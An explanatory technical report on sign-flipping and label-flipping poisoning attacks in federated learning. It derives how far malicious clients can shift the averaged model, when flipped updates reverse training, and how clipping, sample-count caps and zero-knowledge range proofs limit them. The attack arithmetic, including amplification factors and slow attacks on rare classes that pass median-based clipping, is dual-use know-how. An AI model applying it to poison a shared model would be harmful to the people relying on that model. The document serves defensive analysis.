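# Sign-flipping and label-flipping attacks in federated learning: how far they move the average and how to detect them

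## Federated averaging and the two attacks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. A central server sends out the current model, each participant improves it on its own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction in Gboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and WeBank for rating the credit of small firms.

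Each participant, called a client, returns an update to the server listing the change that training produced in each model parameter. The server has to accept these numbers without verifying them. A client can return wrong numbers that are not conspicuously large, and two very easy ways to do this are to reverse the sign of the update (sign flipping) or to train in the usual way on false labels (label flipping). Whoever runs the server needs to know how far such clients can move the shared model and whether comparing the updates would reveal them.

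### One round

In this report, a model is a vector w of parameters. Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit a set of labelled examples. The gradient of the loss points in the direction where it rises fastest, so a client takes small steps in the opposite direction. One round of federated averaging (FedAvg) works as follows.

1. The server picks some clients and broadcasts the current model wₜ to them.
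2. Each client i starts from wₜ, takes one or more gradient steps on its own examples, and ends at a model wᵢ.
3. The client uploads wᵢ or, what comes to the same thing, the update Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ pᵢ Δᵢ

The weights pᵢ add up to 1. McMahan and colleagues set pᵢ = nᵢ/n, where nᵢ is the number of examples client i holds and n is the total across all clients, so three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Much of the research on attacks gives every client the same weight instead. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) do this in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* to match earlier studies. The attacker share δ is the fraction of clients that are attackers under equal weights, or the fraction of the total weight they hold under weights by size.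 If one of the three clients above is an attacker, δ is one third under equal weights and 10%, 30% or 60% under weights by size. Clients report nᵢ themselves and the server cannot check it, so a client can claim more weight by overstating it.

When every client takes a single step of size η on all its data, Δᵢ is −η times its gradient, and the round is one step of ordinary gradient descent. FedAvg is designed to take many local steps per upload, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues. They also tested whether averaging separately trained models works, using two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. The broadcast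 at the start of each round gives all clients the same starting parameters, which makes their updates suitable for averaging and for comparing with one another.

### What the server cannot see

The training data never leave the client, which is the purpose of the method, so nobody at the server can check whether a picture labelled 7 shows a 7. The updates do carry traces of the data. McMahan and colleagues point out that with a simple bag-of-words text model, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. A screen, meaning a test that excludes or down-weights suspicious updates before the server averages them, can use only these traces.

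The traces are harder to read when honest clients differ from one another, as they often do. A hospital that specialises in hearts, for example, sees few broken legs. Such differences in the mix of classes are called label skew, and experimenters usually produce them artificially with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A very large α gives all clients the same mix, while as α approaches 0, each client holds a single class. Even with no attacker, accuracy was as low as 30.1% in the most skewed settings before they changed the server's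 update rule.

Values of α from different papers may not be comparable, because papers divide the data among clients in different ways. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws class proportions for each client, as Hsu and colleagues did, and treats α = 0.5 as severe skew. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) instead draws each client's share of each class. With that method, α = 0.05 leaves a client with two or three classes, while α = 5 is much closer to balanced. The second method also gives clients different numbers of examples, so it changes their FedAvg weights as well as their class mix.

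### Sign flipping

A sign-flipping client computes the update Δ that an honest client would send, but sends −sΔ instead, where s is a positive number. If s = 1, the false update has the same length as the honest one and points in the opposite direction. If s > 1, the attacker also amplifies it.

Under FedAvg, "sign-flipping" refers to two different attacks. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) has the client train honestly, then reverse the sign of every element of the finished update just before uploading it. Li, Ngai and Voigt reverse the gradient at every local step, so the client climbs the loss throughout its training. The two attacks are identical with one local step but differ with more, as an example with a single parameter shows. If the loss is ½w², the gradient is w, so each honest step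 of size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9. Ten honest steps from w = 1 bring it to 0.35, an update of −0.65. The first kind of attacker sends +0.65. The second multiplies w by 1.1 ten times, reaching 2.59, and sends +1.59, which is about 2.4 times the honest length because the slope gets steeper as w climbs. In a model with many parameters, the direction changes too, because the climb is fastest where the loss curves most. A check on update length might stop the second attacker, but it would not stop the first, whose update is exactly as long as an honest one.

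An attacker can use gradient ascent to increase the loss and then shrink the resulting update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) presents such an attack, which rescales the update to the average length of the honest updates available to the attacker. From here on, sign flipping means reversing the finished update unless otherwise stated.

### Label flipping

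A label-flipping client changes the labels in its training data but not the inputs, then trains and uploads as an honest client would. Versions of the attack differ in the rule for choosing the false label. In the table, L is the number of classes, labels run from 0 to L − 1, and the last column applies each rule to handwritten digits.

| Version | Rule | An image of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | l becomes L − l − 1 | gets the label 6 |
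| Cyclic shift | l becomes l + c, starting again from 0 after L − 1 | gets the label 4 if c = 1 |
| One class to another | only the source class changes, say 3 to 8 | gets the label 8; the 8s stay 8 |
| Pairwise swap | two classes trade labels, say 3 and 8 | gets the label 8; the 8s become 3 |
| Random | each false label is a random draw | gets any label |
| Dynamic | l becomes the class a model finds least likely | depends on the image and the model |

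The inverse rule swaps labels in pairs, 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on, and leaves the middle class unchanged when L is odd. Recent papers also use the cyclic shift. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) defines it for a general c, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) moves every digit down by one. "Label flipping" may therefore refer to quite different attacks in different papers.

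The effect of the dynamic version depends on which model the attacker uses to choose the false labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who proposed it, assumed an attacker who has no access to the shared model and trains a surrogate on whatever clean data it has. The attack weakened when the surrogate had a different architecture from the shared model. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, use the current shared model, which gives the attacker better information and lets the false labels change from round to round.

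What the attacker can gain also depends on the rule for changing labels. Inverse, shifted or random labels across all classes damage the model generally, while changing one class to another is meant to cause one particular mistake. Peng and colleagues give the example of an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' mail, where hostile users mark spam as legitimate. The section on flipped labels explains how a false label alters the gradient and where in the network the change is largest.

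### Between an accident and the worst case

Research on attacks usually starts from a much stronger opponent, the Byzantine client, which may send the server anything. The term comes from work on unreliable computers in the early 1980s. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied it to gradient descent and assumed that Byzantine clients know the server's averaging rule, know every vector the others send, and can work together. A single Byzantine client can set a plain average to any vector. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which one client sends minus the sum of everyone else's gradients, so that the total is zero and learning stops. Among 100 similar clients, that vector is about 99 times the usual length. A sign flipper with s = 1 knows nothing about the others and sends a vector of normal length, which caps its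 influence, as the next section shows.

A label flipper has even less freedom. Peng and colleagues define it as a client that may falsify any fraction of its labels but otherwise follows the protocol exactly. Its update must therefore be one that honest training on some dataset would produce, which rules out many vectors. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this restriction with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data, whereas a client that writes its own upload can send any value.

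Mild versions of both attacks can be hard to tell from accidents. A label flipper who falsifies only a fifth of the examples may look much like a careless annotator who mislabels a few. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), one of the earliest papers to test either attack in distributed training, treats both as failures. Labels might change from l to 9 − l through poisoning or a software fault, and a hardware fault might flip the bits that hold the signs of the numbers, so that a machine sends the negative gradient. The cause makes little difference to detection, because the server has to find wrong updates but doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm.

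The names became standard soon after. *RSA* used the term "sign-flipping attacks" in late 2018 and already amplified them, with a factor of −4, and *Zeno++* (2019) replaced each gradient g with −10g. Label flipping is older than federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues trace it to attacks on centrally trained models and credit Fang and colleagues with extending the inverse rule to federated clients. Peng and colleagues list several papers in which some clients relabel chosen source classes as target classes, including one by Tolpegin and colleagues (2020).

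### What each attacker must control

An attacker who flips signs must control the upload, which on a phone means breaking into the operating system or the app. Flipping labels requires only control of the data. Any user has that control on many services and can flip a label by marking a message as "not spam". Shejwalkar and colleagues infer that label flippers could be more numerous. For systems with thousands to billions of phones, they consider up to 0.1% of clients realistic for attacks through data and up to 0.01% for attacks on the update. Earlier experiments assumed 20% to 50%. They note that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones.

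These estimates are for an outsider who must take over other people's devices, and they came partly from conversations with experts. They do not carry over to a federation of ten hospitals, where a single bad participant is 10% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues think sign flipping is unlikely there as well, because contracts bind such clients and professionals maintain their software. That argument is reasonable for outside attackers. It is weaker for a member who cheats, since that member owns the machine that sends the update, and it does not apply to bugs.

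### Counting hits, false alarms and damage

Suppose 20 of the 100 clients in a round are attackers, and a screen excludes 18 attackers and 4 honest clients. Its recall, the share of attackers it excludes, is 18/20, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest clients it excludes, is 4/80, or 5%. The server averages the remaining 78 updates, 2 of which come from attackers. With equal weights, δ drops from 20% to 2.6%.

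The same two rates give much worse results when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, a 5% false-positive rate removes about 50 honest clients, and the detector catches the attacker nine times in ten. Under label skew, those 50 are unlikely to be a random sample. They may well be the clients with unusual data, perhaps the only ones that hold some rare class.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe only the screen, so damage to the model requires a separate measure. For attacks meant to cause general harm, the usual measure is the drop in test accuracy compared with a run without attackers. For attacks meant to cause a particular mistake, there is the attack success rate, the share of test predictions that equal the label the attacker wanted. If attackers relabel 3s as 8s and the model then reads 120 of 1,000 test images of a 3 as 8, the attack success rate is 12%.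 A model trained without attackers might misread 15 of those images as 8, in which case the attack accounts for 105 errors. In a test set of 10,000 digits, that lowers overall accuracy by about one percentage point, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

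## How far a client can move the average with values of ordinary size

Suppose ten clients each report one number and the server takes the plain mean. Nine report 5. If the tenth also reports 5, the mean is 5. If it flips the sign and reports −5, the mean is 4. The false number has the same magnitude as the honest ones, but it lowers the mean by 1.

The same arithmetic works for updates with millions of entries. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a client with averaging weight p, and let C be the largest norm the server accepts. If the honest update is u and the client sends v instead, the average moves by p(v − u). Neither vector is longer than C, so they can be at most 2C apart, and

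influence = ‖p(v − u)‖ ≤ 2pC.

In the example, p = 0.1 and C = 5, so the bound is 1, and the tenth client reached it. A client that cannot lengthen its update moves the average furthest by reversing it, because the exact opposite is the most distant vector of the same length. The bounds for several attackers add up to 2δC, where δ is their combined share of the weight.

All of this depends on the limit C. The other nine clients' values sum to 45, so without the limit the tenth could have set the mean to 100 by reporting 1000 − 45 = 955. The same subtraction proves Blanchard and colleagues' result that a single Byzantine client can set the average to any value, and the proof also holds for a weighted average with any fixed weights.

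### When flipped signs reverse training

A shift of a given size may slow training or reverse it. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out that many guarantees for defended averages only limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean, but gradient descent depends on the aggregate's direction. In their formulation, the inner product of the aggregated gradient and the true gradient (the sum of the products of matching entries) must not be negative, or the loss can be expected to rise.

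Sign flipping is easy to check against this condition when all honest clients would send the same update g. A share 1 − δ of the weight then goes to g and a share δ to −sg, so the average is

(1 − δ)g − δsg = (1 − δ − δs)g.

With δ = 0.3 and s = 1 the average is 0.4g. Training goes in the right direction at 40% of its normal speed. With δ = 0.3 and s = 3 the average is −0.2g, and every round makes the model worse. Reversal requires δs to exceed 1 − δ, or

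s > (1 − δ)/δ.

| Attacker share δ | Average if s = 1 | Average if s = 3 | Reversal needs s above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98g | 0.96g | 99 |
| 10% | 0.8g | 0.6g | 9 |
| 20% | 0.6g | 0.2g | 4 |
| 30% | 0.4g | −0.2g | 2.33 |
| 50% | 0 | −g | 1 |

Attackers who send updates of ordinary size therefore need more than half of the weight to reverse training. At exactly half, the average is zero and the model does not change. *MANDERA* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) treats this case as a separate attack, the zero gradient attack. Its sign flippers send a negative multiple of the mean of all honest updates, which requires knowing what the others send, but the threshold is the same.

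Published tests of "sign flipping" fall on both sides of this threshold. In *RSA*, Li and colleagues used a factor of −4, which reverses training once attackers exceed a fifth of the clients. Plain averaging failed in both of their tests, with four attackers and with eight. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) had 20% of clients send their update reversed and doubled. By the formula, the average is then 0.4g, the same as when 30% of clients attack with s = 1. A result for one pair of δ and s is weak evidence about another pair.

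*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that unamplified sign flipping significantly lowers test accuracy when the server excludes nobody. Slower training is one likely reason, and noise is another. Each client computes its update from a limited sample, so the update contains random error, and flipping its sign doesn't make that error smaller. With δ = 0.3 and s = 1, the useful part of the average shrinks to 40% of its original size while the noise stays the same. The server could recover the speed by taking steps 2.5 times as long, but the noise would grow by the same factor. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take about six times as many clients.

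The 50% figure also assumes that attackers reverse their own updates. Honest updates usually disagree, so they partly cancel and their mean is shorter than any one of them. Suppose each has length 1 and their mean has length 0.2. If attackers know the direction of that mean, they can send vectors of length 1 in the opposite direction, and the overall average then points the wrong way once δ exceeds one sixth. Xie and colleagues note that the true gradient approaches zero as training converges while the random differences between clients remain, so this attack gets easier late in training.

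### Why a limit per round does not limit the final model

The bound 2pC applies to one round, and training may take hundreds. A model with a single parameter w shows how the effects add up. Each honest client has the loss ½(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. It takes one local step of size η and sends the update η(10 − w). A tenth of the clients are attackers. The table gives the average update divided by η, and the value of w at which this average is zero and training stops.

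| What the attackers do | Average update ÷ η | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they train honestly towards 10 | 10 − w | 10 |
| Flip signs (s = 1) with data that aim at 10 | 0.8(10 − w) | 10 |
| Flip signs (s = 1) with data that aim at 0 | 9 − 0.8w | 11.25 |
| Train honestly towards −10 | 8 − w | 8 |

Sign flippers with the same data as everyone else slow training but don't change the value the model converges to. If η = 0.1, the model takes 56 rounds instead of 44 to close 99% of the gap to 10.

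The result changes when the attackers' data differ from the other clients' data, which is the realistic case because of label skew. If a tenth of the clients have data for which the loss is lowest at w = 0, honest training ends at w = 9. When those clients flip the sign, they push w away from 0 and it settles at 11.25. The error grows quickly with the attacker share, and w ends at 17.5 for δ = 0.3 and at 55 for δ = 0.45. As the share approaches one half, the attackers' push becomes nearly as strong as the honest clients' pull, so w has to move further before the two balance.

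A client that trains towards −10 is the simple analogue of a label flipper, since it follows the protocol but has the wrong target. In the first round, starting from w = 0, it has the same effect as a sign flipper whose data would train it towards 10, so the average is 8η in both cases. The sign flipper's influence then fades as the model approaches 10, while the pull towards −10 gets stronger. Longer training therefore removes the error caused by the sign flipper, but the client that trains towards −10 causes a permanent error of 2.

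In this example, the honest clients pull w back harder the further it strays. But a large model also has directions in which the honest losses are nearly flat, so the honest clients barely pull the model back. If clients with 1% of the averaging weight push along such a direction with updates of length 1, the model moves by only 0.01 a round, but by 5 after 500 rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes attackers who hide small errors within the normal variation of honest gradients. By coordinating these errors over many rounds, the attackers can eventually make training diverge.

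### Clipping and the choice of limit

A server that sees individual updates can enforce C by norm clipping. It leaves short updates alone and shrinks long ones to length C without changing their direction:

Δ becomes Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖).

With C = 3, an update of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its size. The server can also reject long updates, or run a range check, which requires every entry to lie between −B and B. A range check limits total length only loosely, since an update with d entries can have length B√d, or 512B for a model with 262,144 parameters. But it does prevent a client from making a huge change to a few parameters.

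Clipping limits the attacker's amplification. If honest updates have length h, a sign flipper can't get more than s = C/h past the clip. With C = 1.5h, the threefold flip by 30% of clients shrinks to s = 1.5, and the average becomes 0.25g instead of −0.2g. Reversal now needs more than 40% of the clients. (The section on setting the threshold gives measured accuracy under threefold flipping.)

The quantity to track is therefore the ratio of C to the honest length, which changes during training. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) observe in *RoFL* that honest updates typically get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed limit gives attackers more and more influence. With δ = 0.1, a limit equal to the honest length at the start lets attackers reverse the average once honest updates have shrunk to less than a ninth of their initial length.

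Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update length against backdoors, attacks that make a model misread chosen inputs while it works normally on the rest. They used handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 photographs with 40. Without a limit, one attacker in one round could make the model read 7s as 1s by scaling its update 30-fold, or green cars as birds by scaling it 100-fold. Limits of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped these single attacks. Against an attacker who took part in every round, limits of 1 for the digits and 5 for the photographs worked with hardly any loss of accuracy. Limits of 10 for the digits and 30 for the photographs were too loose, while limits of 0.1 and 1 slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates so much.

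The right limit depends on the model, the data and the training settings, so Lycklama and colleagues tie it to the median length of the current updates. The median stays within the range of honest lengths as long as attackers are a minority, whereas a few extreme values can shift a mean by any amount. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median, which stopped the attacks without delaying training. The resulting limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for the photographs.

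The multiplier is a compromise, because a server that rejects every update longer than the median loses half of its updates each round, as Lycklama and colleagues warn. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) does set the limit at the median, but it shortens longer updates instead of rejecting them. This loses less but still reduces the influence of honest clients with unusual data, whose updates may well be among the longest.

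In the one-parameter example, a moving limit works better than a fixed one. Against the client that aims at −10, a fixed limit of 3 (again in multiples of η) moves the end point from 8 to 9.67, where the honest updates together cancel the clipped one. A limit of 1.5 times the median length moves it to 10, because the limit shrinks along with the honest updates.

### Caps on claimed sample counts

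Clipping controls only C in the bound 2pC. If the server weights clients by the sample counts they report, each client in effect chooses its own p. Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them claims 10,000. Its weight rises from 10% to 92%, and a sign flip with s = 1 turns the average into −0.83g. Any claim above 900 would reverse training, however strictly the server clipped the updates.

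If the server weights all clients equally, a false example count has no effect. A cap on the count reduces the effect. If the server counts no more than 200 examples per client, the false claim gets 18% of the weight and the average is 0.64g. However, a client that really has 10,000 examples then counts for less than it should. A hospital federation might check the counts against contracts or audits, which isn't possible with millions of phones.

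Neither cap helps if one person registers fifty clients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* suggests registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification.

### Proving the length of a hidden update

Many federated systems prevent the server from seeing individual updates, because the server could reconstruct private data from them. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum. In the basic method, pairs of clients agree on random masks that cancel when the updates are added. Suppose one client holds 5, another holds 4, and their shared mask is 812. The first adds the mask and sends 817, and the second subtracts it and sends −808. The server can't recover either client's value from its masked number alone, but the two numbers add up to 9. With real updates, the clients mask every entry.

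The server can no longer clip updates because it can't measure hidden ones, and a dishonest client won't clip its own. Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL to solve this problem. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let the server verify that a statement about a hidden value is true without learning the value.

1. Clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server announces a limit based on the median. Clients may lie here, but the median tolerates false reports from a minority.
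2. Each client clips its update and sends a commitment to every entry. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the server can't read the value and the client can't change it afterwards. The server can still add up commitments without opening them.
3. The client attaches a proof that the committed values respect the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs, discards updates that fail and flags the clients that sent them. It then recovers the sum of the rest.

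A range check needs a proof that each entry lies within the permitted range. A limit on the norm also needs commitments to the squares of the entries and a proof that their sum is small enough. The proof about the sum isn't enough on its own, because the cryptography keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so a large square can look small. If that number were 101, the square of 45 would be 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5, and an entry of 45 would pass as one of about 2.2. RoFL prevents this by also checking the range of each entry.

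These proofs require a lot of computation and large uploads. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a norm proof took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. Computation and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need an upload of nearly 300 gigabytes per client per round.

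For range checks, the server can save time by asking for proofs on only a random sample of entries, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the entries break the limit, checking about 3,700 leaves only a one in 100 million chance of missing the violation. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. It doesn't work for norm limits, because a single oversized entry can exploit the clock effect and would probably not be in the sample.

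A later system, *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025), needs three exchanges between server and clients per sum, against six for RoFL, and the server still obtains the sum when some clients try to disrupt the protocol. It guarantees that dishonest clients can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within a permitted range, which is the condition behind the 2δC bound. Ma and colleagues assume in their tests that at most 5% of clients are dishonest, so those clients could move the average by up to a tenth of C. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proves a range limit for the whole update without a separate proof for each entry. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients scale their updates to a common length and then prove that the result has that length, within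 a tolerance for rounding.

*SLVR* (2025) avoids these proofs by having several parties compute jointly on data that none of them can read. They calculate the length of each update, find the median length and compare each length with a multiple of that median. Such schemes generally rely on some of the parties not sharing what they know with the others. Lycklama and colleagues report, from conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up such independent servers.

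### What a length limit lets through

Reversing an update changes neither its length nor the size of any entry, so a sign flipper with s = 1 passes every symmetric length or range check that its honest update would pass, and it can supply a valid proof. Cosine distance, by contrast, depends only on direction, so García-Márquez and colleagues combine it with clipping to limit length.

Label skew weakens clipping further. In the one-parameter example, the limit of 1.5 times the median removed all of the permanent damage, but only because the honest clients agreed. Suppose instead that half of the honest clients aim at 0 and half at 20, so their average target is still 10, and that the attackers, a tenth of all clients, again aim at −10. At w = 8 the honest updates have lengths 8 and 12, the attackers' updates have length 18, and the median is 12. The limit is then 18, so the attackers' updates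 pass unchanged and the model ends at 8, as it would without clipping.

Experiments by Lycklama and colleagues show the same weakness with rare inputs. An attacker took part in every round under the median-based limit and tried to make the model misclassify both common and rare images. The attack success rate stayed below 10% throughout training for common images, such as ordinary 7s, because honest clients kept correcting the error. It reached 50% after 75 rounds for 7s written in the European style, and after 500 rounds for photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker wanted the model to classify as trucks. Few honest clients held these rare images, so their updates did little to correct the error. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a limit strict enough to stop this attack would also stop the model from learning unusual examples from honest clients.

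Clipping removed most of the advantage of tampering with the upload. With clipping, attackers who only trained on false labels were at least 60% as successful as attackers who could send any update. The success rate also rose with the share of attackers, which is consistent with the 2δC bound. For common digits, it was close to zero when attackers made up 6.6% of the clients in each round and above 50% when they made up 26.7%.

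Lycklama and colleagues consider the slow attack on rare inputs unlikely in a large phone network because the server picks clients at random, so an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices to take part often enough. This obstacle may not apply in a federation of ten hospitals, where every member may take part in every round.

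## What flipped labels do to a client's update

A client that flips labels still trains in the usual way, which limits how far a false label can push its update. In the last layer of a standard classifier, one false label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, and only for the parameters of two classes.

### The gradient from one example

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector x. The output layer has one row of weights wⱼ for each class j and computes a score zⱼ = wⱼ · x. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

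pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

In this section, p is a predicted probability, not an averaging weight. The label indicator tⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class y:

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

If zⱼ rises slightly, the first term changes at the rate −tⱼ and the second at the rate pⱼ. Since zⱼ = wⱼ · x, the gradient for row j is

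(pⱼ − tⱼ)x.

Each row's gradient is the same vector x multiplied by a different number, which is negative for the labelled class and positive for all others. A client steps against the gradient, so training moves the labelled class's row towards x and the other rows away from it. The gradient over the whole output layer has length ‖p − t‖ × ‖x‖.

Changing the label from class a to class b raises the multiplier in row a by 1, lowers the multiplier in row b by 1, and leaves the other rows the same. The gradient therefore changes by x in row a and −x in row b, a change of length √2‖x‖, or about 1.41‖x‖. The predictions cancel out, so the change is equally large in the first round and the last.

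The gradient itself also has a maximum length. The multiplier for the labelled class is −(1 − p_y), and the other multipliers are positive and add up to 1 − p_y. The squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum, so

‖p − t‖² ≤ 2(1 − p_y)² ≤ 2.

The output-layer gradient is never longer than √2‖x‖, whether the label is true or false. Peng and colleagues prove a similar limit for a whole client with any number of false labels, which matters when choosing between the plain average and other aggregation rules.

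### An example with three classes

Suppose the true class is 1 and the attacker changes the label to 2. The table shows the result for an untrained model with uniform predictions and for a model that has learned something.

| Predictions | Label | Multipliers of x in rows 1, 2, 3 | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 (true) | −0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.816‖x‖ |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2 (false) | 0.333, −0.667, 0.333 | 0.816‖x‖ |
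| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 (true) | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.374‖x‖ |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 (false) | 0.7, −0.8, 0.1 | 1.068‖x‖ |

At the start, when the model gives all three classes equal probability, the honest and flipped gradients are equally long, so their lengths can't be used to tell them apart. Their directions already differ by 120°. Once the predictions are 0.7 for the true class and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, the angle is 154° and the flipped gradient is 2.9 times as long as the honest one. With predictions of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 57 times as long, because the model is almost correct and the honest gradient is close to zero.

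With only two classes, flipping an example's label exactly reverses the direction of its gradient. If the model gives the true class probability p, the flip is equivalent to a sign flip with s = p/(1 − p). So s is 1 for an untrained model and 9 for one that gives the true class a probability of 0.9.

### From one example to a whole client

A client averages the gradients of its n examples. If m of them have their label changed from a to b, the client's gradient changes by (m/n)x̄ in row a and by −(m/n)x̄ in row b, where x̄ is the mean feature vector of those m examples.

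In this example, a client holds data from ten equally common classes and relabels every example of one class as another. For simplicity, we assume that all examples of a class share one feature vector of length 1 and that the vectors of different classes are perpendicular. The table compares the gradient computed from the flipped labels with the one computed from the honest labels.

| Probability of the true class | Length ratio, whole output layer | Angle, whole output layer | Length ratio, the two rows | Angle, the two rows |
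|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (untrained) | 1.0 | 27° | 1.0 | 64° |
| 90% | 4.1 | 90° | 9.0 | 116° |

In the trained model, flipping a tenth of the labels is enough to rotate the output layer's gradient by 90 degrees. The model already predicts the other nine tenths well, so those examples contribute little to the gradient. The rows for the two affected classes change more than the layer's gradient as a whole, in both length and direction.

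The flip also changes the gradient passed back to the earlier layers, which starts as Σⱼ (pⱼ − tⱼ)wⱼ, by wₐ − w_b, the difference between the two rows. But these layers mostly extract features that all the classes use, and they hold most of the parameters, so the effect of the flip is hard to see there.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, measured how visible flipped labels are in a client's update. They trained the same client twice on CIFAR-10 photographs, once with true labels and once with its cats labelled as dogs. The model was ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters.

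| Part of the update | Length, true labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Rows for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The two full updates are almost identical, but their rows for cat and dog point in clearly different directions. The other eight rows also differ slightly, probably because the client took many local steps, and the two runs make different predictions after the first one. This comparison covers only one client, but it agrees with the derivation. Several detectors described later examine only the rows for the flipped classes.

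### How much the length gives away

The length of p − t measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) calls this length EL2N and uses it to score training images. Images with corrupted labels tended to score higher than the rest, and corrupting an image's label tended to raise its score.

A high score doesn't prove that a label is false. If the model misclassifies an example of class 1 with predictions of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the true label produces a gradient of length 1.068‖x‖, the same length as the flipped one in the table. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) notes that the raw score is sensitive to outliers and to how quickly the model learns each class, so it compares each example only with others that have the same label.

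A federated server receives only one update per client, with no scores for single examples. An honest client with unusual data may send a long update for the same reason a label flipper does, and a few false labels among many true ones may add little to an update's length. *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size, which clipping leaves unchanged.

Length also becomes less informative if the model learns the false labels, because p − t is close to zero again once the model predicts class b for a relabelled example. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had fitted 99% to 100% of their wrong labels, using photographs that human annotators had mislabelled. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly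 chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Gradient length, the loss and a related measure reached only 0.73 to 0.76. A score based on where in the network each example's gradient falls reached 0.94 to 0.96, because the gradient still resembled that of the true class.

Models usually learn the true pattern before they fit false labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this for a simple model with two clusters of data, some of them mislabelled. Early in training, the model keeps moving in roughly the right direction, and its accuracy improves even on the mislabelled examples. The best time to look for long gradients is therefore after the model learns the true classes but before it fits the false labels. The shared model may never fit the false labels if honest clients outnumber the attackers. But if an attacker takes many local steps in a round,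 its own copy can start to fit them within that round, which would shorten its later steps.

### Why one class suffers and overall accuracy hardly moves

When an attacker relabels dogs as cats, the false gradients push the dog row away from the features of dogs and pull the cat row towards them. A photograph of a ship has different features, so its scores barely change. Honest and malicious clients also label ships the same way, so their updates for that class reinforce one another.

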